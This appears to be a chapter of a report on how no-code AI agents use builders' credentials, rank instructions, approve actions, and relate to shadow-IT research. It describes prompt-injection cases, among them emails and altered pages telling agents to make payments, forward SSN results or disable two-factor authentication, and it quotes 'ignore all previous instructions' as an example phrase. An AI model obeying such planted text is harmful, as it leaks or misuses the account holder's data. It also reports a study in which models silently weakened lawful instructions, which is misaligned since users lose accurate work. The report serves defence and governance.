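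An outsider can also use an agent's authority under any of the three arrangements. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment. The agent forwards that request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the rule that this job was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The credential identifies the caller but doesn't show that the request came from a stranger's email.

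### Why builders still lend their accounts

One reason vendors let builders share their own credentials is that colleagues often have no account to use. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Duffy (2026) described an agent connected to ServiceNow, a system for handling IT requests. He wanted his team to ask it questions in Teams, but Copilot Studio prompted each of them for a ServiceNow connection, which they didn't have. His own access was read-only, which he thought was enough. A coworker eventually showed him where to find the setting for maker-provided credentials, and the agent worked.

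Microsoft's guidance recommends using the author's credentials for low-risk tasks, such as finding a support team's phone number from a postal code, and the user's credentials where access to the data is restricted. Duffy's agent falls somewhere between the two. ServiceNow records may be harmless, or they may include an employee's complaint about a manager, and read-only access could cover either kind.

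The other reason is technical. An agent can use Lee's account only if Lee has connected it, and often nobody in particular is running the agent. A schedule starts Dana's expense agent on Friday, and other agents start when a file arrives or a customer fills in a form. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* (May 2026 version) states that event triggers in Copilot Studio can use only the maker's credentials. If the agent is to run unsupervised, every action that requires a sign-in must use them too, because nobody will be there to enter a password.

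This creates a risk for a builder who starts with a private automation and later shares it. Dana might build a Copilot Studio agent that needs her credentials to file incoming invoices overnight. If she then gives Lee access so he can ask it about an invoice, he may be able to use her account through the same connections. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, Copilot Studio warns her before publication that the agent will use her credentials and that users may reach data they shouldn't. She could avoid the problem by keeping this agent private and building a second, shared agent that answers questions using each user's own account.

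Another option is to use triggers that run on end-user credentials. Microsoft announced a public preview of these from 30 July 2026, in a notice republished by itelio, an IT services company. Lee could then have a shared agent work in the background on his behalf, with his access. This helps when each run belongs to an identifiable person, but not with Dana's Friday run, which handles everyone's receipts at once.

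Chat channels have a similar difficulty, even though people are present. Anyone in the finance channel can address the agent, but Slack can't pause a run while that person signs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). Every connection must therefore be in place before an agent can work there. If Dana has set her agent to use each person's own account, she has to change those connections before adding it to Slack. The agent also keeps one memory for the whole channel, whereas in ChatGPT it keeps a separate memory for each user.

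OpenAI tells builders to use a service account for these connections. For those who use a personal account anyway, it suggests a trusted, employees-only channel and limits on what the connection can do. This advice is sensible, but Dana can connect her own mailbox in a minute, while getting a service account usually means asking IT to create one and decide what it may open. That extra step is useful because it brings in someone who can ask whether the agent should have the access.

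### What administrators can restrict

To control this in Copilot Studio, an administrator first has to know the defaults, but Microsoft's descriptions of them seem to conflict. Microsoft states that both end-user and maker-provided credentials are enabled by default. In its February security post, it writes in one paragraph that "certain tools" use the author's credentials by default, and in another that tools use end-user credentials by default.

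Distinguishing the default from the available options resolves most of the conflict. Builders can choose either kind of credential unless an administrator removes one. When a builder adds a connector or an automated workflow, the default is end-user credentials, according to Microsoft's May 2026 description of its security scan. If she changes the default, the scan warns her before she publishes. Older event triggers are the main exception, since they offer no choice. The February remark about "certain tools" may refer to these triggers or to earlier versions of the product, but the post doesn't name the tools.

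An administrator can remove the maker-provided option in the Power Platform admin center, the control panel for Copilot Studio and related products. The restriction can apply to one environment (a separate space for a group of apps and agents) or to a group of environments. It covers connectors, built-in actions and workflows, and also blocks stored credentials such as API keys. According to a notice republished by itelio, the restriction is off by default, and Microsoft previewed it in September 2025 and scheduled its general release for 25 August 2026.

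The restriction takes effect almost immediately, on both existing and new agents. The next time Lee starts a conversation, the agent asks him to sign in. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because no user is there to sign in. An administrator who turns the restriction on for the whole company could stop dozens of useful automations the same day, including some that people may have forgotten they depend on. Microsoft suggests applying it to sensitive environments where people share agents, so unshared background agents could still run in other environments.

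In ChatGPT, a role permission controls who can publish agents with agent-owned connections. The permission covers both personal and shared accounts, so an administrator who grants it to let members use service accounts also lets them publish agents that use their personal accounts. OpenAI recommends granting it only to people who understand the risk and checking their agents regularly. Administrators can also limit what any agent in the workspace may put in a request to an app, whichever account the agent uses. For example, they can restrict the recipients of an email.

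Microsoft has also been working on a narrower control that would detect dangerous combinations instead of banning an option. It would stop people from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, such as the maker's credentials, but still let them build and test those agents. According to the notice republished by itelio, the start date for the public preview is 24 July 2026, and the checks apply when a maker designs, publishes or shares an agent. Microsoft (2026) planned general availability for September, but its roadmap still listed the feature as "in development" in August. Microsoft cautions that its planned release dates may change and that a planned feature may never be released, so an administrator should confirm that this one is working in the company's own environment before relying on it.

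If it works as described, this control would suit Dana better than a ban. Her overnight invoice agent could keep using her account, and Copilot Studio would intervene only when she tried to share the agent. The control's value will depend on how well it detects unsafe identities. For example, a service account with access to 5,000 files exposes more than Dana's account does, even though it isn't a maker's credential.

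### An agent that doesn't check who is asking

All the counts above assume that the agent can identify Lee as its user. Copilot Studio normally requires users to sign in, but a maker can select "No authentication", which lets anyone with the link use the agent. This setting controls who can talk to the agent and is separate from the one for credentials, which determine what the agent can open for them.

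In its February post, Microsoft illustrates the danger with an imaginary help-desk agent. Someone on a support team connects the agent to a company database through an MCP tool so it can look up customer information. That person decides the agent doesn't need authentication because only colleagues will use it and the data belongs to employees. No security team reviews the decision. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten common faults its post describes, and that agents like it are surprisingly common, though it doesn't give a number.

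The maker mistakes sharing a link with colleagues for restricting the agent to them. If one colleague forwards the link to a supplier, the supplier can use the agent too. People outside the company can't open any files on its shared drive themselves, so an unauthenticated agent running on Dana's account would expose all 400 of hers to the supplier, compared with 280 to Lee. The agent can't use the user's permissions instead, because it can't identify the user.

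Copilot Studio warns makers about this choice when they design an agent and again when they publish it, and administrators can forbid it for one environment or the whole company. Microsoft also publishes ready-made searches that security teams can use to list agents that need no authentication and published agents that use their maker's credentials. These searches help find agents built before anyone set a rule.

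### Crossing permission lines on purpose

Notion's documentation presents the same kind of exposure as a benefit and says it is "by design". In its example, a finance team builds an agent called BudgetBot and gives it access to private pages containing budget templates, approval workflows and spending guidelines. The team then shares BudgetBot with the heads of other departments, who can't open those pages. A department head can ask BudgetBot whether a purchase needs approval and get an answer based on those pages.

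There is a good case for letting BudgetBot read files that its users can't open. Without it, the department head would email someone in finance, who would look up the answer in one of those files, and nobody would call that a security breach. Companies employ people partly to answer questions from records that others don't see, and an agent can do some of that work without the wait. If BudgetBot used each person's own credentials, it would be useless to the people it is for. The finance team also chose BudgetBot's pages individually, so the team can work out what it is exposing, which Dana could hardly do for all 400 of her files.

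A finance employee asked about one guideline would probably answer without sharing the rest of the document, but BudgetBot can provide anything from a short summary to the full text. Notion tells builders that sharing an agent gives people "access to everything the agent can see", so the finance team should give BudgetBot only pages it is willing to let every department head read in full.

Notion lets a company restrict access to individual database rows, so that the head of marketing, for example, sees only marketing's budget in a table covering every department. A Custom Agent uses its own permissions, not those of the person asking. If BudgetBot can see the whole table, the head of marketing can ask it what engineering spends. If the finance team has given it permission to edit, users can also have it make changes.

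A harder objection is that the person who builds an agent may not be entitled to share everything she can read. The finance team wrote BudgetBot's pages and can decide who learns what is in them, but Dana may not have that authority over all of her agent's files. Suppose that finance owns 30 of the 40 files her agent exposes to Lee, and HR owns the other ten, which Dana can open because she checks payroll costs. Her manager can approve sharing finance's files, but neither Dana nor her manager can approve sharing HR's, and choosing the agent's files carefully doesn't change that. With Dana's own credentials, the same question arises for 280 files, and probably nobody has checked who owns them.

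Notion's rules don't prevent this. To let an agent edit a page, the builder needs Full Access, the level that includes the right to share it, but she can let the agent view any page she can view herself. So someone HR has allowed to read a page can add it to an agent and give other people answers from it.

Anyone who can read a page can also copy it into an email, and no permission system prevents that. A defender of this rule could point this out, but an email sends one document to people the sender has picked. The agent keeps answering questions from the page, including later versions, for everyone who can use the agent. Dana may not know what they ask. Someone who would hesitate to forward an HR file might add the folder containing it to an agent without thinking of that as sharing.

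In Notion, Custom Agents appear in a page's share menu alongside people, and the page's owner can remove one even without access to the agent itself. But the agent may already have been answering questions for weeks when the owner opens that menu. An agent that reads a file through Dana's personal account is harder to spot, because the file's sharing settings list Dana but not the agent.

Notion and Copilot Studio both show the builder their warnings about sharing. These warnings help if she has made a mistake, for example by forgetting that the agent can read her mail, but not if the decision belongs to someone else. Duffy knew that his agent would use his ServiceNow account, wanted it to, and was satisfied that read-only access was enough. But it was up to whoever ran ServiceNow at his company to decide whether his teammates could see those records, and Copilot Studio had no step for asking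 that person.

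## Whose instructions the agent follows and who approves its actions

When Lee asks Dana's agent a question, the language model receives his message along with Dana's standing instructions, and then the text of any emails and files it opens. These texts may contradict each other, so model developers train their models to rank instructions by source, and they publish the ranking.

### How model developers rank instructions

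OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives every instruction a level of authority. Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one, and if two are at the same level, the later one takes precedence.

| Level | Source | In Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override | A refusal to help with fraud |
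| System | OpenAI's rules for a product or group of users | Rules OpenAI sets for ChatGPT |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | Dana's standing instructions |
| User | Whoever is using it | Lee's request |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weaker defaults, which context can override | The style of a reply |
| No authority | Tool results, attached files, quoted text | Receipts, emails, the expense policy |

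OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". But the principle that agents should limit side effects, such as sent emails and deleted files, moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though it may make little difference in practice.

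Dana's place in the table is an inference. OpenAI defines developers as customers of its API, meaning people whose software calls its models, but it also counts people who extend ChatGPT with custom GPTs. Workspace agents are the successor to custom GPTs, and the builder's instructions serve the same purpose in both, so Dana's should rank as a developer's.

OpenAI wrote that role for businesses and programmers. It gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to lose out in an open market. But Lee has only one finance department to send his receipts to, so competition doesn't protect him from its rules. OpenAI also advises developers to put untrusted text in specially marked blocks, or in a data format such as JSON, so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. A programmer can do this in the code that assembles the model's input,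 but Dana types sentences into a box and relies on ChatGPT to label the text from her mailbox.

Seniority also doesn't affect the ranking. A request from the finance director ranks below the instructions of Dana, who works for him. In the Slack channel, he and Lee would presumably both count as users, and if their requests conflicted, the agent would follow the later one.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar order with different names: Anthropic, then operators, who build products on Claude, then users. A person's role in the conversation determines whether they count as an operator, so a finance employee can be one. If Dana built her agent in Notion with a Claude model, she would be doing an operator's job, but Notion would also be an operator and would control how her text reached the model. The two documents differ more in approach than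 in ranking. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

### When Dana, Lee and the company disagree

Suppose Dana has told the agent to leave claims above $500 for her, and Lee asks it to record a $640 hotel bill. Dana's instruction prevails under both rankings. In an example from OpenAI, a developer has forbidden a maths tutor to give out answers, and the tutor should keep offering hints even when a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The agent should likewise decline Lee's request and tell him so, because otherwise he might think it had recorded the claim.

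Lee might try splitting the bill into two claims of $320, each under Dana's limit. OpenAI tells its models to follow the intent of an instruction as well as its wording, so the agent should leave both claims for Dana. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision adds that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

A harder conflict arises if Dana's instructions work against Lee. For example, her department might be over budget, so she tells the agent not to mention the meal allowance that travellers can claim. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a shop's agent not to bring up other stores, and the model should comply. Similarly, Dana's agent could probably leave out the allowance unless Lee asked about it.

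If Lee does ask, answering "no" would be a lie about money the company owes him. The 2025 Spec forbids the model from quietly applying a builder's instruction in a way that misleads the user, except when the instruction is explicitly marked as confidential. Even then, the model should normally refuse to answer rather than lie, which would at least prompt Lee to ask someone else. The agent's instructions are also hard to keep confidential in ChatGPT, where anyone with "Can chat" access can read them.

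Some of OpenAI's protections are root-level rules, so no builder can remove them. The model must refuse to facilitate illegal conduct, protect people's private information and avoid discriminating on protected traits when it helps with decisions. If Dana told the agent to question older employees' receipts more strictly, it should ignore that instruction. Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but doesn't let them turn it against them. By default, Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even when it can't explain why, and should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests. Neither document clearly requires an agent to mention the allowance to someone who doesn't know it exists.

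In the remaining conflict, Lee's request is consistent with Dana's instructions but violates company policy. The policy requires a manager's approval for any hotel above $200 a night, and Dana forgot to include this in the instructions. Lee asks the agent to record a single night at $300. Dana's instructions permit it, so the model detects no conflict. It might infer that expensive hotels need someone's approval, but it couldn't infer the threshold.

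OpenAI's ranking has no level for an employer. Only OpenAI can write system-level rules, and the model's duty to operate within the law doesn't cover a company's hotel limit. Attaching the policy as a file isn't enough, because OpenAI gives files no authority unless an instruction delegates some to them. Dana would have to write something like "Apply the expense policy in the shared files, even where it contradicts these instructions." The agent would then have to follow the hotel rule, but only because of Dana's instruction, which Dana could delete.

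That sentence would also let anyone who can edit the policy file change what the agent does. OpenAI describes a case where a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page. The assistant should notice that the page tells it to disable two-factor authentication, and ask before doing anything. It would be much harder for the agent to notice that an attacker had raised the hotel limit from $200 to $2,000.

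Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The hotel bill is a harder case than a request for a bomb recipe because everyone involved is honest and the party with the most authority in the company hasn't given the model any instructions.

### How reliably models comply

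These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. It has since built tests to measure how well models follow the Spec, and found that GPT-5 and later models do so more consistently than earlier ones. This result is for the whole Spec, not the ranking alone.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested whether models do what a single business user lawfully and clearly asks. AlShikh gave 15 models the same 145 work requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing an HR policy, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, although Gemini 4 Neon reached 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 12.4%.

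The two Claude models altered 66.7% of the HR prompts and 65.4% of the financial and wealth management prompts, compared with 5.1% and 6.5% for the other models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's overrides, the model replied in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

Whether a model has weakened an instruction is partly a matter of opinion, especially in law and HR, where a model may add a caveat that a careful colleague would also have added. Each prompt came from one person, so the experiment can't show whose instruction a model follows when a builder and a user disagree. It does show that a model can fail to follow an instruction fully even without an attack or a competing request. If Dana tells her agent to write that the company will refuse receipts older than 90 days, and the model writes that it "may" refuse them, she will think the agent is following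 her rule until she reads one of the emails.

### Instructions and enforced limits

An enforced limit applies whatever the model outputs, because other software checks each request and blocks those that break the rule. This matters most when someone is trying to manipulate the agent. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable got a no-code travel agent to reveal customers' card details and book a free trip despite its restrictive instructions.

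Action constraints in ChatGPT are limits written in plain language that ChatGPT turns into enforced rules. If Dana makes "email only people at our company" a constraint, the agent can't use the mail app to write to anyone else. If she only writes it in the agent's instructions, the model may misread it or let a later message override it. OpenAI also gives the example of a constraint that lets an agent read only one Google Doc. Dana could use that constraint to let her agent read the expense policy but nothing else in the shared drive.

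The constraints apply to requests that the agent makes to an app, and only some apps support them. They don't filter the data that comes back, as the earlier example of the search for "confidential" showed. They also don't limit what the agent writes to Lee in the chat, since a reply isn't a request to an app. A rule about recipients doesn't restrict the email's content, so the agent could send one colleague's medical receipt to another without breaking the rule.

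Many of Dana's instructions can't become constraints. "Query anything that looks like a personal purchase" requires the model to judge each receipt. Dana can still limit the damage from a bad judgement, for example by letting the agent create draft claims but not final ones, if the accounting connector offers both actions.

The rule behind a constraint can also be wrong. If Dana misses a mistake when she reviews the rule, ChatGPT will enforce the mistaken rule every time.

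### Text that informs the agent without instructing it

Dana's agent has to rely on what employees write to it, because the amount, the date and the name of the hotel all come from emails. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between using such text to settle a choice within the permission already granted and using it to expand that permission. In their example, an agent is allowed to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, which settles a choice the user had already permitted. A retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, but doing so would be a new disclosure that nobody has approved.

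By the same test, Dana's agent can learn from an employee's email that the hotel cost $640, but the email can't authorise the agent to change the bank account for reimbursements. Emailed approvals are harder to classify. A message that reads "Approved, Sam" counts if Dana's instructions name Sam as someone who can approve hotel bills and the message really comes from Sam. Otherwise it is only a claim that an approval exists. Restricting Sam to "yes" or "no" wouldn't remove the need to check that someone gave Sam the right to decide, because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, even a one-word answer can release confidential data if the workflow acts on it.

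In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text written like an instruction into material the agent will read. This can work because the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. Labels marking each message's source help only as far as the model has learned to follow them. OpenAI warns that without clear formatting, it can be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish malicious text from a developer's instructions.

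In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The last line of the article is an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" and forward the results to an outside address. The model should write the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. Dana's Friday run is more exposed because an attacker needs only her email address to send it a similar instruction, and the agent may open the message when nobody is there to answer a question.

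An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would be less useful. For example, a hotel's invoice may ask the payer to quote a reference number, and the agent should do so. OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. When an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model should ask. This advice is sensible, but an attacker could still make a malicious request look like routine paperwork.

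Summaries make the problem worse. If the agent condenses Lee's email to "Sam approved this claim", the next step has no record that the statement came from Lee, who wants the money. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its evidence and recording which decisions the source of that evidence may influence. They also review systems that keep planning separate from the data an agent reads. One, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and checks it against policy before a tool runs. In such an agent, an email could supply the amount of a claim without adding a payment to the agent's list of tasks.

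### Who can change the instructions

A colleague with editing rights can rewrite the agent's instructions directly, whereas an attacker who sends an email has to fool the model. Suppose Dana gives Lee "Can edit" access before her holiday so that he can update the claim limits. He adds a line telling the agent to post everyone's hotel bills in the team channel each Friday. The agent now reads Dana's mailbox for a purpose she never chose, and Lee's line has the same priority as a developer's instructions. Lee hasn't changed her mail connection, and her mail provider still receives requests from the same application with the same token.

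OpenAI restricts editors' control over the agent's setup more than their control over its instructions. Only the owner can set up channels or custom MCP connections, and some app accounts and shared skills stay tied to the owner. Once the agent is active in Slack, only the owner can add or update its apps. These limits would stop Lee from connecting a payroll system to Dana's agent, but he could still change how it used her mail.

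Dana may not know who all the editors are. An owner can give editing rights to a whole group, and anyone who joins the group later receives them automatically. The workspace's administrators manage the membership, so without any action by Dana, a new member of the finance team could gain the power to redirect an agent that runs on her account. If she discovers a bad change, she can look through earlier versions of the agent and republish one.

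Notion protects the connection itself more tightly. According to its permissions page, written while Custom Agents were in beta, an editor can change the instructions and add or remove Notion pages, but can't edit an outside connection that someone else set up. If a colleague has connected a private Slack channel that the editor can't open, the editor can only delete that connection or create a new one. Notion also lets editors read every chat users have had with the agent, so Lee could see what his colleagues had asked it, including any questions about their own claims.

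Neither product fully solves Dana's problem, because both let editors redirect connections they don't own. A stricter design would suspend her connection whenever someone else changed the instructions, until she reviewed the change. That would be a nuisance for a team that edits its agent every day, but reasonable for an agent that reads a personal mailbox.

### Who approves an action taken in Dana's name

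ChatGPT asks for approval before an agent sends or changes anything, unless the builder has altered the setting. This may not protect Dana, because ChatGPT doesn't necessarily ask her. OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the Malay edition of a help page for administrators, says that a workspace agent's builder decides which app actions are available and when "end users" must approve them. The company's app permissions, which determine when ChatGPT asks for approval in ordinary chats, don't apply to these agents.

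Suppose Lee runs the agent and asks it to email a hotel about a missing invoice. The agent sends mail through Dana's own account. ChatGPT prompts Lee to approve the message, he clicks yes, and the hotel receives an email in Dana's name that she has never seen.

Dana arguably agreed to let Lee approve routine emails, such as a request to a hotel. She connected her account, shared the agent with him and left the approval prompts on, so she presumably expected him to answer them. The argument is weaker for a message she would never have let him send from her mailbox by hand, and sharing an agent doesn't involve telling ChatGPT which messages those are. Lee's click shows that he wanted the email sent, but Zhou and Zhang would also require that someone had given him the authority to approve it.

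A company normally wants someone other than the claimant to check an expense claim. If Lee asks the agent to record his own receipt and then approves the action, he has approved his own claim. Dana was supposed to check it, but because the agent uses her login, the accounting system may record the entry as hers. An auditor would then see her name on the entry, although she had no part in it.

OpenAI's idea of an agreed scope doesn't resolve this. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before it books anything. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope. This works well for a traveller spending from their own account, but in Lee's run, Lee agrees to the scope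 as the user and the agent carries it out through Dana's account.

Scheduled runs have the opposite problem, because there may be nobody to ask for approval. If Dana wants the Friday run to record claims while she is away, she will probably set that action to "Never ask". The controls are set for the agent, so the same setting would presumably apply when Lee runs it on a Tuesday, and he could record a claim without even seeing an approval prompt.

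Dana can reduce the risk by keeping the Friday agent private, or by using a custom setting that skips the prompt for recording claims but keeps it for sending email. These settings control whether ChatGPT shows the prompt, but she can't use them to send it to someone else. It still goes to the person running the agent, even when that person is the claimant.

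## What research on shadow IT and citizen developers found

Dana decided whose account her agent would use and when it would ask for approval, and nobody in IT reviewed those choices. Employees have made similar choices for decades when building spreadsheets, databases and small apps for their own work. Researchers have studied why employees build these tools, how well the tools work and who takes charge of them once the company finds out.

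### Hidden, open and approved tools

In *Shadow IT*, Haag and Eckhardt (2017) define the term as hardware, software or services that employees build, introduce or use for their jobs without the organisation's explicit approval, or even its knowledge. Their article is a short conceptual review with no new data. Because the definition depends on approval, shadow IT can exist inside software the company bought. One of their examples is an employee who automates repetitive tasks with unapproved macros, small programs that run inside Excel.

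Some shadow IT is not secret. Haag and Eckhardt note that IT managers may ignore it when forcing people back to the official system would have more drawbacks than benefits. Kopper, Fuerstenau and colleagues (2018), in *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, find the term "overt shadow IT" confusing and prefer "business-managed IT" for systems that a department runs openly.

Citizen developers are employees outside IT who build software with tools that the IT department provides, recommends or tolerates. *Democratizing Software Development* (Binzer and Winkler, 2022) reports that keeping to authorised tools largely prevents shadow IT.

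These definitions conflict in the case of Dana's agent. Dana is a citizen developer because her company enabled ChatGPT's agents and connectors. But her agent also resembles the Excel macro, because the company approved the product and nobody approved most of what she does with it. An administrator who enables an agent platform may think the company has dealt with shadow IT when it has only approved the tool.

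### Why employees build their own tools

The broadest review is by Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*. They collected 107 journal articles and conference papers published between January 2000 and August 2018 and recorded which themes each one discussed. These were the most common:

| Causes | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
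| Shortcomings of official systems (41%) | Productivity (33%) | Security and privacy risks (33%) |
| IT and business units out of step (41%) | Innovation (25%) | Poor integration and inconsistent data (28%) |
| Employees' motivation and their peers' behaviour (30%) | Agility and flexibility (16%) | Duplication and inefficiency (26%) |
| Slow IT departments (21%) | Satisfied users and customers (11%) | Loss of control (22%) |

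The percentages are shares of publications, so they measure researchers' attention and can't show how often anything happens in companies. Most of the publications were qualitative, typically case studies and interviews, and 22 had no empirical data.

Still, the cases follow a familiar sequence. A department asks IT for a tool, IT doesn't fully understand the work, the request waits in a queue, and even a small pilot needs extensive documentation. Eventually someone in the department builds the tool themselves. Ducker Carlisle's programme for employee-built AI began with a similar backlog.

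Better official systems might not be enough to stop shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which people who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as people who didn't. They also cite a study in which 80% of employees who violated IT standards didn't know they were doing so, and another in which four of nine organisations had no policy that covered shadow IT.

The benefits can be substantial. At one company, employees built a web platform for construction drawings, order scheduling and calculations, which sales representatives and engineers used to manage orders. There is also some evidence that people perform better with tools they built than with tools others built for them. However, Klotz and colleagues found that the expected economic benefits had appeared in only a few cases.

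Many of the harms come from depending on one or two people who know how the tool works, often haven't written it down, and may leave. Departments also see the dangers differently from IT. In one set of interviews about cloud services, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did. A company that lets each department assess its own tools will probably accept more risk than one that leaves this to IT.

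### Errors in spreadsheets

Research on spreadsheets gives the most precise measure of how well employee-built tools work. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviewed experiments and inspections going back to the 1980s. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells.

A total may depend on a long chain of cells, so even a low error rate per cell can make an error somewhere in the chain likely. If each of *n* cells has a probability *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 3.9%, the probability is 63% for a chain of 25 cells and 98% for a chain of 100.

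Spreadsheets in actual use were no better. Inspectors examined 85 of them, usually for several days each, and found errors in 94%. The sample may not be typical, because commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections and companies may be more likely to pay for audits of complicated or important spreadsheets. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* also questions whether laboratory results apply to ordinary workplaces, because nobody had watched people at work closely enough to see them make the errors.

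Professional programmers have error rates similar to the builders', so the builders' errors can't simply be blamed on a lack of training. In four large collections of inspections from industry, professionals made errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. Experience doesn't help much after the first six months or so. According to Panko, testing is what protects professional software. A single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in code, so software companies use teams of three or more. People inspecting spreadsheets in experiments found about 60% of the errors, and in one study of experienced developers, no participant found them all.

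Panko also found that spreadsheet builders were consistently overconfident. People remember catching mistakes but can't know how many they missed. This is a good reason for someone other than Dana to check a tool before her colleagues rely on it, though a colleague in finance might spot a wrong expense rule sooner than anyone in IT.

### What organisations do when they find out

*Leaving the Shadow* compares 27 hidden systems, based on 35 interviews with people in different jobs and industries, and identifies four outcomes after a company discovers one. The company may phase the system out, replace it, keep it under the IT department's management, or keep it under the business unit's management.

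Klotz and colleagues also describe shared responsibility, in which the IT department typically provides the platform, manages the security risks and helps with implementation, while the business unit decides what the tool should do and often designs it. For Dana's agent, IT could set up a service account that can open only the receipts mailbox, and finance could write the expense rules and check the results.

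Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2017), in *A Multiple Case Study on the Nature and Management of Shadow Information Technology*, explain how companies divide the work between IT and the department according to the risks, how specific the task is to the department, how uncertain the task is, and how widely people use the system. Klotz and colleagues likewise suggest that IT take over critical systems and leave those of limited scope with the department. They think a complete ban is generally unreasonable because it would discourage employees and lose the benefits, except for critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

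In citizen development, organisations plan for shared responsibility from the start. Binzer and Winkler reviewed 79 sources on the practice. Many favoured central IT governance, and authors regularly urged IT departments to act as partners to the employees who build applications. In some of the models reviewed, employees build a prototype and professionals finish it. At the oil company Shell, a "do it yourself" programme produced more than 1,000 citizen developers and more than 75 applications within a year.

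Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in citizen development. Only 19 of the 79 sources were academic. The other 60 included blog posts, news articles and white papers, some of them from low-code vendors such as Pegasystems and Betty Blocks. Binzer and Winkler required each of these 60 to score at least 10 out of 19 on a checklist, but freedom from vested interests was worth only one point. Few of the sources discussed problems, and only one explicitly criticised the concept. Binzer and Winkler's questions for future research include who should maintain the software and whether it pays off at all. *Establishing a Low-Code/No-Code-Enabled Citizen Development Strategy*, by Binzer, Fürstenau and colleagues, later drew on 24 companies to propose a framework for these programmes, but companies that have already started a programme can't show how they would have done without it.

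Another difficulty in applying this research to Dana's agent is that the studies mostly divide responsibility between the IT department and the business unit that built the tool, but some of the files her agent can read belong to a third department, HR.

### What carries over to agents

The reasons people build their own tools apply well to agents. Dana has a tedious task and a description of it, and her IT department has other priorities. The dependence on one person also applies, and it gets worse if the agent uses her account. The findings on errors need more adjustment because an agent differs from a spreadsheet in three ways.

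A spreadsheet holds data, often copied from somewhere else. If Dana emails the wrong person a spreadsheet of claims, that person gets only the claims in that file. But her agent has a standing credential for her mailbox, so anyone who can direct the agent may get access to messages that arrive next month.

An agent also acts by itself. A wrong total in a spreadsheet usually does no harm until somebody reads it and acts on it, and that person may notice that it looks odd. An agent set to "Never ask" can misread a receipt and record the claim before anyone has looked at either.

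The third difference, which affects testing, is that an agent may treat the same receipt differently on two Fridays. A spreadsheet normally gives the same answer whenever it has the same inputs, so a corrected formula stays correct. Suppose an agent mishandles 2% of receipts at random. If Dana tries it on 20 sample receipts before sharing it, she has a 67% chance of seeing no mistakes. If it then processes 50 receipts a week, it will mishandle an average of one a week. A larger test would reduce the risk, but she would have to repeat it whenever OpenAI changed the model or someone edited the instructions. Panko's advice to test much more than feels necessary therefore applies even more strongly to agents, although a single inspection gives less assurance.

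Agents may also be more numerous. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that they could make shadow IT grow much faster, because they make tools almost free to build, act with the user's privileges and leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved. Their model of the number of unapproved tools is:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t)

X(t) is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*. Each month, a share δ of them disappears because the company retires them or people abandon them. A(t) is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and each creates ρ new tools a month. A share φ of the tools can also create tools, and each of those produces σ more a month. If σφ is greater than δ, tools create new ones faster than existing ones disappear, and the total grows exponentially.

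Canale and Soulis argue for this without measuring it, and they know of no measurement of σ. The exponential case also seems a poor fit for Dana's agent, which records claims and doesn't build software. If φ is zero, the total levels off at ρ/δ tools per employee once everyone uses agents. If each employee adds half a new tool a month (one of the paper's illustrative values) and 5% of tools disappear each month, the total levels off at ten per employee. If 15% disappear each month, it levels off at about three. A company of 200 people would still have more than 600 tools to track, so making tools easy to build can overwhelm a review process even if no agent ever builds another.

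### Surveys of unapproved AI use

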